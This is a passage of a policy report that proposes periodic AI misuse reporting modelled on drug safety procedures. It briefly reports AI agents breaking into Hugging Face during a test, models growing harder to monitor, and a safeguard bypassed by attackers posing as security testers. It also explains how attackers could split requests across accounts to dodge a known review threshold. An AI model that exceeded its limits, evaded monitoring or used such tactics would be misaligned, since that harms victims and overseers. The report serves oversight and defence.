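A restricted programme would lose the benefits of open release. Researchers can study an openly released model in detail, hospitals can use it without sending patients' records to another company, and defenders can use it in countries where the big developers do not sell access. The added danger of release depends on what people can already download. Under section 505-1, the FDA considers how often a harm occurs without the drug, and the equivalent for AI is how much a new model adds to what attackers already have. Withholding weights achieves little if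 equally capable ones are available elsewhere, but releasing the weights of the first model with some dangerous ability also defeats every other developer's restrictions on that ability.

The FDA refuses to approve a drug whose risks would exceed its benefits even with a REMS. The developer of a downloadable model would have to apply a stricter test before release, asking whether the benefits would exceed the risks even if no restriction worked. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can start by giving access to a few customers and reverse that decision later.

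## From a report to a required change: who decides and with what power

An AI developer that restricts access to a model can lift the restriction whenever it likes, while a drug company needs the regulator's agreement to lift one on a drug. In the EU, filing a periodic report also starts a procedure with fixed dates, which ends in a binding decision about the drug's licence.

### The 120 days after filing

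EMA first checks the technical side of the file, without judging its content. A lead assessor then takes over. For a drug licensed centrally by the EU, the assessor is a member of PRAC, the agency's safety committee. If the drug has only national licences, one member state leads. When several companies sell the same substance, the assessor reviews all their reports together.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
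| 0 | The procedure starts |
| 60 | The lead assessor sends a preliminary report |
| 90 | The company replies, and committee members or member states comment |
| 105 | The assessor updates the report if necessary |
| 120 | PRAC adopts a recommendation |
| 134 | A second body adopts an opinion, if PRAC wants to change the licence |
| Up to 67 days later | The European Commission issues a decision, where the procedure needs one |

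The usual figure of 120 days therefore covers only the recommendation, and a binding change can take 201 days. If a reporting interval ends on 30 June, the company has until 8 September to file. Even if the procedure started that day, PRAC would make its recommendation on 6 January and the Commission might not decide until 28 March, almost nine months after the interval ended.

By day 90, the company must answer the assessor's questions, comment on any new label wording, and justify any disagreement. It can't extend this deadline. If it strongly objects to the updated report, it has two working days to say so and can ask to defend its position before PRAC in person.

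The procedure can end in four ways:

- **Maintain.** The licence stays as it is, and the procedure ends with PRAC.
- **Vary.** The terms change, for example through a new warning or a narrower approved use.
- **Suspend.** The company loses the right to sell the drug for the time being.
- **Revoke.** The company loses the licence.

A change applies to every product in the procedure, normally in the same words.

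The company does much of the work, since it has to judge whether its own data justify a new label and propose the text. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on Periodic Safety Update Report (PSUR) Single-Assessment (PSUSA)* (2026), assessors should concentrate on what the company sent and need not routinely search the literature or the EU's adverse reaction database. This makes hundreds of assessments a year manageable, but an assessor may miss something the company left out. Assessors who know of a relevant source can make the company discuss it.

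### How much evidence a change needs

The guidance from April 2026 has no fixed number of cases. As a general principle, the more patients have taken a drug, the more evidence regulators need before they change its label. Suppose a blood disorder strikes two people in a million each year without any drug. Among 10,000 patients treated for a year, the expected number of cases is 0.02, so five cases would be alarming. Among ten million patients the expected number is 20, and five reports could easily be coincidence. (They wouldn't prove the drug safe either, since doctors report so few of the reactions they see.)

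As an exception, a single well-documented case with a definite causal link may be enough at any stage of a drug's life, depending on the kind of harm. A convincing case might be a patient who fell ill soon after each of three doses and recovered in between, with no other likely cause for the illness.

Regulators need an especially good justification for requiring a change if clinical trials found the harm as often in patients who did not take the drug as in those who did. They also consider whether a biological mechanism is plausible, how long the drug has been on sale, and how important it is to patients.

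The exception fits AI misuse better than the general rule does. A developer's logs can show exactly what a model did for an attacker, so one campaign can prove that a safeguard fails. In the GTG-1002 case, the safeguard that failed was Claude's defence against people who pose as security testers. But a long record of safe use is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a drug, because attackers keep finding new methods.

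Assessors can also record poor data as a compliance issue for the company to fix in its next report. If the concerns are serious, regulators can order an inspection or add them to one already planned. Inspectors also check the integrity of the company's safety database, which assessors see only in summary, so a company that sends vague figures risks having officials examine the records behind them.

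### Semaglutide and sudden loss of sight

Semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy, treats diabetes and obesity. In July 2024, doctors at Mass Eye and Ear, a Boston hospital, reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* on NAION, a condition in which the optic nerve loses its blood supply and the patient can suddenly lose sight in one eye. Among their patients with type 2 diabetes, an estimated 8.9% of those on semaglutide developed NAION within three years, compared with 1.8% of those on other diabetes drugs. The estimates were based on 17 and 6 cases, respectively.

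These rates could not apply to ordinary patients, because patients at a specialist eye hospital already have eye problems. A later study of more than 400,000 Danes with type 2 diabetes found about twice the risk with semaglutide, but far lower rates in both groups.

PRAC began a review in January 2025 and asked for evidence from trials, patient reports, laboratory work and the literature. In June it concluded that NAION was a very rare side effect, meaning it affects at most one user in 10,000. It estimated about one extra case for every 10,000 people who take the drug for a year. EMA recommended adding NAION to the product information, with advice to see a doctor quickly after a sudden loss of vision and to stop the drug if the doctor confirms NAION.

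At that rate, a million people taking semaglutide for a year would have about 100 extra cases. Regulators judged that the benefit to the other patients was larger, so they changed the licence but kept the drug on the market. Most changes that come out of drug assessments are similarly small, a few lines that let doctors recognise a harm sooner.

### How often an assessment changes anything

Most assessments lead to no change in the licence. According to EMA's annual reports from the late 2010s, roughly one in five led to new product information. Regulators rarely suspend or revoke a licence through a periodic report, partly because they usually move a serious dispute into a fuller review that allows more input from outside experts.

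One in five overstates the effect of the routine checks, because some of those changes would have happened anyway, through a separate signal review or at the company's own request. Research by Jean Lester and colleagues on American label changes made in 2010 found that reports from doctors and patients had contributed to about half of them. That supports collecting such reports, but it can't show how much the fixed schedule added.

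A new label may also fail to change what doctors do. In 2012, Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of FDA safety warnings and found that some warnings had quick and strong effects, while many had delayed effects or none.

### The FDA's power to order a new label

Until 2007 the FDA had to negotiate most label changes with manufacturers. In February 2001, for example, an advisory committee discussed evidence of heart attacks linked to the painkiller Vioxx. The FDA and the manufacturer then argued over the label for 14 months, and the new one came out in April 2002. The company withdrew the drug in 2004.

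The 2007 law that created REMS also let the FDA order label changes. Once the agency tells a company that new safety information belongs on the label, the company has 30 days to propose a change or explain why it disagrees. Discussions should normally last no more than another 30 days. The FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply, or less time if it wants to appeal.

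That adds up to about 90 days, compared with 201 in the EU, but the American clock starts only after the FDA has decided that a change is needed. Filing an American periodic report does not start a procedure with a decision date, so the agency could take a year to decide. The EU's timetable requires a decision even if the decision is to change nothing.

### Benefits are weighed for each approved use

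The ICH guideline asks companies to weigh benefit against risk separately for each approved use, because a risk that is acceptable in one illness may not be in another. For example, the 2018 ban on valproate in pregnancy covered migraine, which has many other treatments, but not cases of epilepsy with no suitable alternative.

The company describes how serious the illness is, what the drug achieves and what else patients could take. It then considers how serious, frequent, predictable and reversible each important risk is. It does not consider cost, so a safe and effective drug keeps its licence even if it is poor value for money. Health services or insurers decide whether to pay for it.

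Assessors assume that a licensed drug's benefits exceeded its risks at the start of the reporting period, then ask whether new information changes that. The European Medicines Agency warns that an "unchanged" verdict does not endorse every approved use, since the assessors looked only at what was new. They can remove a use on safety grounds but can't add one, however good the results. A company that wants a new use has to apply for it with full evidence.

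### The Commission's powers over AI models

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can take steps that loosely resemble those available to drug regulators.

The European Commission can first ask the provider for information. Under *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The provider must answer, and remains responsible if its lawyers send something incomplete or misleading. The Commission can also test a model itself.

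Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can then ask a provider to take steps to comply with its legal duties, to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request mitigations only where its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. If a provider offers its own mitigations during talks, the Commission can make them binding, much as drug regulators turn a promised study into a condition of the licence.

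A Commission "request" is stronger than the word suggests, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a requested measure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. As a safeguard against misuse of these powers, the Act lets the EU's Court of Justice review every decision and change the fines, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

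A drug regulator can change a label because of one strong case of a harm that affects a few hundred people. The Commission could not order a mitigation against romance scams on that basis unless it judged them a systemic risk. If a provider had ignored one of its existing duties, the Commission could more easily use its compliance power, but that route depends on how much those duties cover.

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

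The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

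On 11 September, a Commission spokesman answering a question about OpenAI's agents told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). During a test in July, hundreds of the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Lawyers then disputed whether the Act covered such incidents at all (Constantin, *AI must remain under human direction*, 2026; on the case itself, see Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Some argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. A court may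 have to settle this. The question matters less for misuse, because most customers who misuse a model use one the company already sells.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

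The commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, explained this second round by saying that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She also thought that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Periodic drug reports provide this kind of overall view, and a fixed schedule would have made the companies compile the cases without being asked.

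By early December the Commission had not publicly announced any recall, restriction or fine under these powers. Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step and an investigation as a possible next one, though several newspapers had called the Commission's questions an investigation. Civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go further by using evaluations, removal from the market and fines, and to check what providers declare about themselves.

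If Mätzler's date is right, 2 December was 100 days after the first requests. By that point in a drug review, the company would have received the assessor's preliminary report and replied to it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the office had held its powers for four months and was dealing with a new kind of incident. But the Act sets no date by which the Commission must reach a conclusion about a model, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a slow regulator was overworked or just unhurried.

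Most of this activity concerned models that acted outside their instructions. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model complain about its provider. These channels could bring in evidence of misuse that a developer left out of its own report, as the EU's database of suspected reactions does for drugs.

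The Commission took its most direct action on misuse in this period under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act. On 2 December, the day the AI Act's ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps off their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

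### Whether a report can compel a mitigation in the United States

The American state laws give officials information but not a drug regulator's power to act on it. In California, a developer's quarterly summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which cannot order the company to add a safeguard. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to follow its published framework. A report can therefore lead to a mitigation only if the developer had already promised it.

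New York came closer to creating the power to require changes. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act replaced that rule with duties like California's.

| Who receives the information | Can it require a new safeguard? | Is there a deadline for a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| EU drug regulators | Yes, by changing the licence | Yes, up to 201 days |
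| FDA | Yes, through a label order or a REMS | Only after it notifies the company |
| European Commission, for AI models | Yes, if the developer breaks a duty or an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk | No |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No | No |
| New York's new office | No | No |
| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | No; they check compliance | No |

Recipients without formal powers can still have some effect. An official who sees the same weakness in three summaries can press the companies about it, and lawmakers can use the evidence to write a stricter law. Companies may also prefer to fix a problem before they have to describe it. But this pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation, which are probably not the ones with the worst safeguards.

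### A general-purpose model has no approved use

A drug regulator weighs harms such as liver damage against a drug's benefit for a particular illness in a particular group of patients. A general-purpose AI model has many uses, such as writing software, tutoring children and answering questions about cancer, and no authority has approved it for any of them. A regulator weighing the model's misuse against its benefits would therefore have to decide which benefits to count.

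Counting all of a model's benefits would make the test useless. Suppose a model has 100 million users who each gain €50 a year from it, or €5 billion in total, while criminals use it to steal €200 million. The benefits are 25 times the harm, so a regulator that looked only at the overall balance would require no change. Now suppose a filter could prevent half of the thefts and would cost honest users €10 million in refused requests and wasted time. The filter would be worth having, even though the model passed the overall test without it.

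The regulator should therefore assess what each safeguard adds, comparing the harm a filter prevents with the legitimate work it blocks. It could reject a filter that saved €100 million but cost honest users €300 million. Drug regulators do something similar when they vary a licence, since they have to justify a new warning even if the drug is clearly worth keeping.

A regulator could treat some narrow AI abilities almost like a drug's approved use. Help with changing a virus's properties benefits a fairly small group of scientists, and the possible harm is easy to name, so the regulator could ask vaccine researchers what they would lose without it. It could not do the same for general programming, because the skill that helps a company find a bug in its software also helps an attacker find it. There the regulator would have to distinguish between users as well as abilities, as OpenAI and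 Anthropic already do through their restricted access programmes.

Developers could instead declare their own list of intended uses. This would help with products built for one purpose, such as a medical assistant. For a general model, developers would probably list many respectable uses and the regulator would learn little, since fraudsters would use the same letter-writing ability as everyone else.

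Drug regulators compare a medicine with the other treatments available, and an AI regulator would need to make a similar comparison for both benefits and risks. If other models can do the same work, a legitimate user loses little when one model refuses, but a criminal can also switch to another model. EU drug regulators avoid a version of this problem by changing every product with the same substance at once. To do the same for AI, the Commission would have to send the same request to several developers, whose models and safeguards differ.

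Since most victims of AI misuse don't use the model themselves, a regulator would also have to weigh harm to people who get no benefit from it. Drug regulators have some experience of weighing harm to people other than a drug's intended patients. In 2012 the maker of the painkiller Opana ER introduced a tablet that was harder to crush. Some people who had snorted the drug began to inject it, and shared needles spread HIV in a rural county in Indiana. In 2017 the FDA's advisers voted 18 to 8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. The agency asked the company to stop selling it, and the company agreed.

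For Opana ER, the FDA weighed the harm from abuse against the pain relief for patients who took the tablets as prescribed. A regulator of AI misuse would need to make the same kind of judgement, and this example suggests that it is possible. The judgement was easier in this case, though, because other painkillers could replace the drug and the FDA had only one main benefit to weigh.

Virkkunen has offered a simpler rule, that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if the company itself says it is very dangerous (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Drug regulators do allow some dangerous drugs, and patients who take clozapine are better off as a result. The rule would also give developers a reason to describe their models as harmless to avoid a ban.

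Excluding cost needs some adjustment for AI. When a regulator judges a safeguard, it could sensibly ignore the developer's lost sales, as drug regulators ignore the maker's profits. But it should still count the benefits users lose, such as when a model refuses to answer a hospital security team's urgent question.

### Publishing detection methods helps misusers

Publishing how regulators found a side effect does not change the side effect, and it lets doctors repeat the analysis, look for the same symptoms and argue about the result. But criminals also read reports on AI misuse, and some will use them to improve their methods.

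Suppose a developer's staff review any account that triggers five warnings in a week. If the report includes this rule, an attacker who needs to send 100 suspicious requests can open 25 accounts and send four from each without triggering a review. If he doesn't know the rule, he has to guess the limit, and he loses an account if he guesses wrong.

Security experts hold that a cryptographic system should stay safe even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key, because secrets leak and outside experts find mistakes that insiders miss. Developers should follow the same principle where they can. For example, requiring written permission from a network's owner works about as well when everyone knows about the requirement.

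Detection is different because it depends partly on surprise. A bank can tell customers that it watches for fraud without telling them which payments will trigger a call. Publishing those triggers would make even a good system less effective, but the need for secrecy doesn't excuse poor detection.

The details that would help an attacker, such as how much misuse a filter misses, are often the same ones that would embarrass the developer. A developer could withhold a bad result on security grounds, and the public could not tell whether the reason was genuine, so someone outside the company has to see the full report.

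Some information becomes safe to publish with time. Once an attacker has abandoned a web address, publishing it does the developer no harm and may help a victim find an old break-in. A developer can also describe a trick after blocking it on every model. It should wait longer if the trick still works elsewhere, because the description would put other companies' customers at risk.

### Confidential reports and public outcomes

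EMA publishes regulators' conclusions on drug companies' periodic safety reports but does not routinely publish the reports themselves. The conclusions appear either on a medicine's own page or, for nationally licensed drugs, in a list. They are also recorded in EMA committee minutes. Anyone can request an underlying document under EU law on access to documents, though the agency may remove parts of it.

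The reports are less secret within the procedure. EMA does not regard properly presented report data as commercially confidential, and it shares the unredacted assessment with every company involved. Those companies may use the information only for the procedure. A generic manufacturer can therefore learn what its competitor found about the shared substance, but can't use it in an advertisement.

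For AI misuse, the detection methods, error rates and open investigations would go to the regulator, and the public would get the decision and the reasons for it. Without revealing which attacks got through, the regulator could announce that a developer's safeguards against a certain kind of hacking had missed their target twice, that the developer must limit access by 1 March, and that the regulator would check the result in the next report.

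Drug decisions have to be public because doctors and patients carry them out. Many AI measures need no help from the public, since the developer can change a filter overnight, so a regulator might be tempted to settle everything in private. Victims, researchers and honest customers would then be unable to judge whether the system worked. So far the Commission has been less open than EMA, which publishes in advance which substances it will review and when each report is due. The Commission has not officially named the companies that received its first safety questions, and it declined to say which model versions are available in the EU.

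Sharing reports among developers would also be useful, but it carries more risk than sharing drug data. An employee could leak a list of misuse methods that go undetected, and a company might study a rival's weaknesses for commercial reasons. The drug rule against using shared data for other purposes would help prevent commercial use. To limit leaks, the regulator could pass on only what another developer needs, such as the account details of a group that has just switched to that developer, and withhold the rest.

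## What a recurring misuse report would contain

Researchers and companies have proposed several ways for AI developers to report harm, but few include a report on a fixed schedule. Drug safety reporting relies on both urgent notices and a scheduled report. A recurring misuse report could keep most of the scheduled drug report's structure, though 12 of the 20 sections would need new contents.

### Existing proposals

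*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), by a group at Stanford, makes a detailed case for reporting by event. It would require developers to tell the government about a narrow set of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures. One office would receive the reports and pass each to the agency with the right expertise. Users, and companies that build on the models, could report lesser harms voluntarily. The paper compares 11 reporting systems, including those for drugs, aircraft near misses and data breaches, and recommends starting with few categories because too many trivial reports would hide the serious ones.

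Gailmard and colleagues prefer event reports to periodic ones because companies that assess their own risks every quarter, as they do for the US Securities and Exchange Commission, choose what to emphasise. A report on an actual event gives the regulator the facts and leaves the company less discretion. This is a fair criticism of documents like Anthropic's Risk Reports, but a developer also uses discretion when it decides whether an event qualifies. They acknowledge that event reports cannot show how large a risk is without a figure for how much people use the model. A scheduled report would supply that figure.

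*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) applies the same trigger to dangerous abilities. If a developer or outside researcher found that a model could help a non-expert make a chemical weapon, they would tell a coordinator in the US government, who would alert the agencies able to prepare. The warning could arrive before anyone had misused the model, but it wouldn't cover what customers did later.

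*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists most of what a misuse report would contain. Developers would tell governments how people use their models, what harms and near misses have occurred, and how the safeguards work. For biology, they would include records of users who broke the rules. Independent experts and other developers would also receive the information on harms and safeguards, but developers would receive it only if they contributed information themselves. The proposal leaves open how often developers should report, and whether a set date or a new model ability should trigger a report.

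Under a voluntary agreement signed in March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information continuously about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits the first year of sharing with concrete improvements at member firms but gives no figures. The brief distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies the authorities after a defined event, but has no category for scheduled reports to a regulator.

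The closest existing model is a standard for reports on internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out one format designed to satisfy California, New York and the EU. A developer would send the regulator a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, when it began using a substantially riskier model internally. It would send an update within 14 days if new evidence undermined the argument, and would also report every three months in case many small changes had added up to a large one. Like the drug system, the standard combines scheduled reports with reports triggered by events, but it covers misbehaving models and misuse by employees, so fraud by a customer would not appear.

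Other researchers borrow directly from drug safety, but they start from its continuous monitoring. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) adapts pharmacovigilance to AI systems in use, and ranks cases by severity so that one grave incident can count for more than many minor ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) uses regulators' databases of suspected drug reactions as a model, partly because a regulator that collects reports itself depends less on a company with reasons to keep quiet. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar database for AI, where people who interact with a system could report harm. The database is inspired partly by the American system for reporting vaccine reactions.

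| Proposal | Who reports to whom | When | Event-driven or periodic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gailmard and colleagues | Developers, and volunteers, to a government office | After a severe event | Event-driven |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Developers and outside researchers to a US government coordinator | When they find a dangerous ability | Event-driven |
| *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* | People who interact with an AI system to a shared database | When they believe the system has harmed them | Event-driven |
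| Kolt and colleagues | Developers to governments, other developers and experts | Left open | Could be either |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies to one another | Continuously | Neither |
| Delaney and colleagues | Developers to the regulator | Every three months, and within 14 days if the safety case fails | Both |

### The drug report's sections, adapted for misuse

The next table covers the 20 sections of the periodic drug report in order. It is written for a system in which each developer files one report for the whole company every six months, within 30 days of the cut-off date. Anthropic already meets a 30-day deadline of its own for Risk Reports.

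| Drug report section | For AI misuse | Minimum fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | Kept | Company, period, cut-off date, models and products covered |
| 2. Worldwide approval status | Changed to release status | Date of first outside access to each model; how and where customers can get it |
| 3. Actions taken for safety reasons | Kept | Safeguards added, loosened or switched off, with dates and reasons |
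| 4. Changes to reference safety information | Changed to rules and known methods | Changes to the usage policy and to the list of known misuse methods |
| 5. Exposure | Changed | Accounts and conversations by product; share of traffic checked |
| 6. Summary tables of cases | Changed | Confirmed campaigns by type and outcome, for the period and in total; flags raised and reviewed |
| 7. Clinical trials | Changed to safeguard tests | Number of test attacks, share stopped, who ran the tests |
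| 8. Non-interventional studies | Changed to studies of real traffic | Sample size; estimate of the cases that the safeguards missed |
| 9. Other trials and sources | Changed to outside reports | Cases from victims, banks, police and other developers |
| 10. Laboratory and animal data | Changed to capability tests | New or stronger abilities in hacking, biology and other listed areas |
| 11. Literature | Kept | Published research on misuse of the company's models |
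| 12. Other periodic reports | Dropped | None, since one report covers the company |
| 13. Lack of efficacy in controlled trials | Dropped | None |
| 14. Late-breaking information | Kept | Important cases found after the cut-off date |
| 15. Overview of signals | Kept | One row for each signal, with a permanent identifier |
| 16. Evaluation of signals and risks | Changed | Evidence for closing each signal; for groups, whether they returned |
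| 17. Evaluation of benefits | Changed to effects on honest users | Legitimate requests refused; waiting times for restricted access |
| 18. Integrated benefit-risk analysis | Changed | Harm prevented and work blocked, for each major safeguard |
| 19. Conclusions and actions | Kept | New measures with deadlines; changes to the standing plan |
| 20. Appendices | Changed to a confidential annex | Detection rules, error rates, account details |

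Section 13 of a periodic drug safety report covers trials in which the drug didn't work, since some patients with a serious illness may have gone without effective treatment as a result. An AI misuse report can omit this section because nobody needs protection from a model's failure to write a convincing phishing email.

The outcome column in section 6 is new. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that figures such as Anthropic's count of banned accounts mix harms that may have happened with harms the company prevented. A report should therefore sort campaigns into those the safeguards blocked, those the model helped but that have no known victims, and those with known victims. This would help readers interpret changes between reports, since a rise in blocked campaigns could be good news, unlike a rise in known victims.

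Section 3 has to cover safeguards that the developer loosened or switched off, because companies are least likely to announce those changes. Under this rule, as soon as Anthropic discovered that its bioweapons filters were not running on some platforms, it would have had to list those platforms.

Two of the rules in Delaney and colleagues' standard would improve any of these sections. A developer that leaves something out must explain why it would be uninformative, because otherwise the regulator can't tell whether the omission was deliberate. The developer must also give the strongest argument against its own conclusion. For example, if it concludes that fraud has fallen, it should discuss whether fraudsters have learned to avoid its filters.

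### Two reports from an imaginary developer

The following example condenses two successive reports on fraud into one page. The developer and all the numbers are invented.

| Field | Report filed in July 2027 | Report filed in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1 January to 30 June | 1 July to 31 December |
| Changes to safeguards | None | New fraud classifier from 1 July; the old one ran beside it for comparison |
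| Accounts; conversations | 20 million; 400 million | 26 million; 600 million |
| Conversations checked for fraud | 360 million (90%) | 540 million (90%) |
| Confirmed fraud campaigns | 120 | 210 (168 with the old classifier) |
| Estimated share of campaigns found | 60% | 75% (60% with the old classifier) |
| Outcomes | 70 blocked; 38 helped, no known victim; 12 with known victims | 140 blocked; 50 helped, no known victim; 20 with known victims |
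| Campaigns since reporting began | 120 | 335, including 5 from before July that the developer found late |
| **Signal F-01:** customers claim to be building a bank's support assistant, then use it to trick the bank's customers | Noticed 12 May. Three campaigns, 41 accounts; one bank reported victims. **Ongoing** | 19 campaigns since January. Safeguards missed 104 of 200 disguised test requests. **Closed: identified risk** |
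| Action on F-01 | Closed 41 accounts; planned a search of older logs and a test by 30 September | Since 1 November, customers must prove that a bank hired them; risk added to the standing plan |
| **Signal F-02:** many new accounts from one city ask how to copy bank login pages | Noticed 3 June. **Ongoing** | A university confirmed that the accounts belonged to a security course. **Closed: refuted** |
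| Legitimate requests refused, in a sample of 1,000 from financial firms | 12 | 19 |
| Strongest argument against the conclusion | Only one bank replied, so F-01 may be more widespread | Just one F-01 campaign has begun since 1 November, but the groups may have moved to other developers |

The number of fraud campaigns detected on the platform rose by 75%, from 120 to 210, but the old classifier would have found only 168, a like-for-like rise of 40%. Conversations grew by 50%, so the number of campaigns per conversation fell by about 7%.

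F-01 shows why the same identifier has to appear in both reports. In July the developer had only three campaigns and a suspicion to report. It promised a log search and a test by a fixed date, so the regulator would have noticed if the January report had left them out. The search found five older campaigns, and the developer found 11 new ones between July and December. The developer then closed the row and moved the risk to the standing plan.

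If the bank's customers had lost large sums in May, the developer should have sent an urgent notice rather than waiting until July. The scheduled report would still have been useful because it required the developer to look for other campaigns that used the same trick.

After reading the January report, the regulator could make the new check binding so the developer couldn't drop it when sales slowed. It could also ask the other developers whether anyone had tried F-01 on their models since November. The new check may explain why refusals rose from 12 to 19 per thousand, but a difference that small could easily be chance, so the regulator would want a larger sample before objecting.

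### What has to exist first

These figures mean little unless every developer uses the same definition of a confirmed campaign. Platform reports under the EU's Digital Services Act are already hard to compare. The Act requires online platforms to file a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content, and *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares the number of statements with each platform's average monthly users. Pinterest filed about two statements per user, TikTok 0.95, X 0.0034 and LinkedIn 0.0033. TikTok's rate is about 280 times that of X, and a regulator can't tell from the totals alone how much of the gap is due to differences in users, moderation or counting.

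Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous AI capabilities were too vague. A vague definition can lead companies to report too much, to avoid blame for silence, or too little, for fear that a report will fall outside legal protection. For misuse, a confirmed case could mean activity by one person or group that a trained reviewer has judged to be a deliberate attempt to cause one of the listed harms. The definition would need examples of hard cases, such as a student who writes a phishing email for a class. The regulator could then give the same 100 files to reviewers from every company and see how often they agreed.

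Someone also has to read the reports. Kolt and colleagues want a recipient that can keep secrets, understand the technology, act on what it learns and stay independent of the companies. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. Gailmard and colleagues contrast the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget for fiscal year 2024 with Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Reading reports costs far less than building models, though. If six developers each filed two reports a year and four people spent six weeks on each report, the work would take 288 person-weeks, or six to seven full-time staff. The harder problem is probably hiring people who can tell a sound test from one that just makes the developer look good, because the developers want to hire them too.

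Developers will also need legal protection for what they submit. Kolt and colleagues note that a duty to disclose test results may discourage companies from testing rigorously. Similarly, a company that expects lawsuits over section 8 has a reason to sample as little traffic as it can. The American system for reporting aviation near misses offers people who use it protection from some penalties. Gailmard and colleagues suggest similar protection for AI developers that report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent.

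If this protection meant that a report could never lead to anything unwelcome, developers would file it and carry on as before. One solution is to protect developers from fines for weaknesses they disclose, but allow the regulator to order them to fix those weaknesses. Victims could still sue over the harm, using evidence from outside the report. The protection should not cover a false or incomplete report. Many companies left requested data out of their REMS assessments, and the FDA had no power to punish them for it.

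Regulators could also set some consequences in advance. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes classifying types of harm by phase, from rare emergence to rapid expansion and beyond, and supervising a type more closely once it crosses a set threshold. Under such a rule, F-01 might have triggered monthly reports on that method once it passed ten campaigns.

### The cost

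Kolt and colleagues list the resources needed for evaluation, documentation and reporting among the obstacles to their proposal, but give no figure. A rough calculation suggests that a large developer could afford to review the flags. If reviewers check 1,000 flags for each type of misuse and spend ten minutes on each flag, they need about 167 hours per type, or 1,670 hours for ten types. That is about one full-time year per report, so a company that reports twice a year would need two reviewers. Even if investigations, testing and legal work took nine times as long as the review, the company would need about 20 people in total, and some of them already do this work for the threat reports.

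Filing duplicate reports may be a greater burden than writing one. A developer that files separate documents in California, New York and the EU will spend much of its reporting time rearranging the same facts. Regulators could accept one misuse report in place of several, as drug regulators do with the international format. Delaney and colleagues would also let a developer refer to recent expensive tests instead of repeating them. This is sensible if neither the model nor the attackers' methods have changed much, but each report needs new case counts.

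Governments can limit their own costs by starting small. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that event reporting would not necessarily need a new agency or massive spending, and that governments could expand it over time. Periodic reports could also start with hacking and fraud, which probably produce enough cases to test the format.

### Box-ticking

A company can fill in all 20 sections and still tell the regulator very little. The REMS assessments are evidence that this happens, and Gailmard and colleagues complain that what companies tell American investors about AI risk tends to include little technical detail. Staff who write the same document twice a year will also be tempted to copy the previous one.

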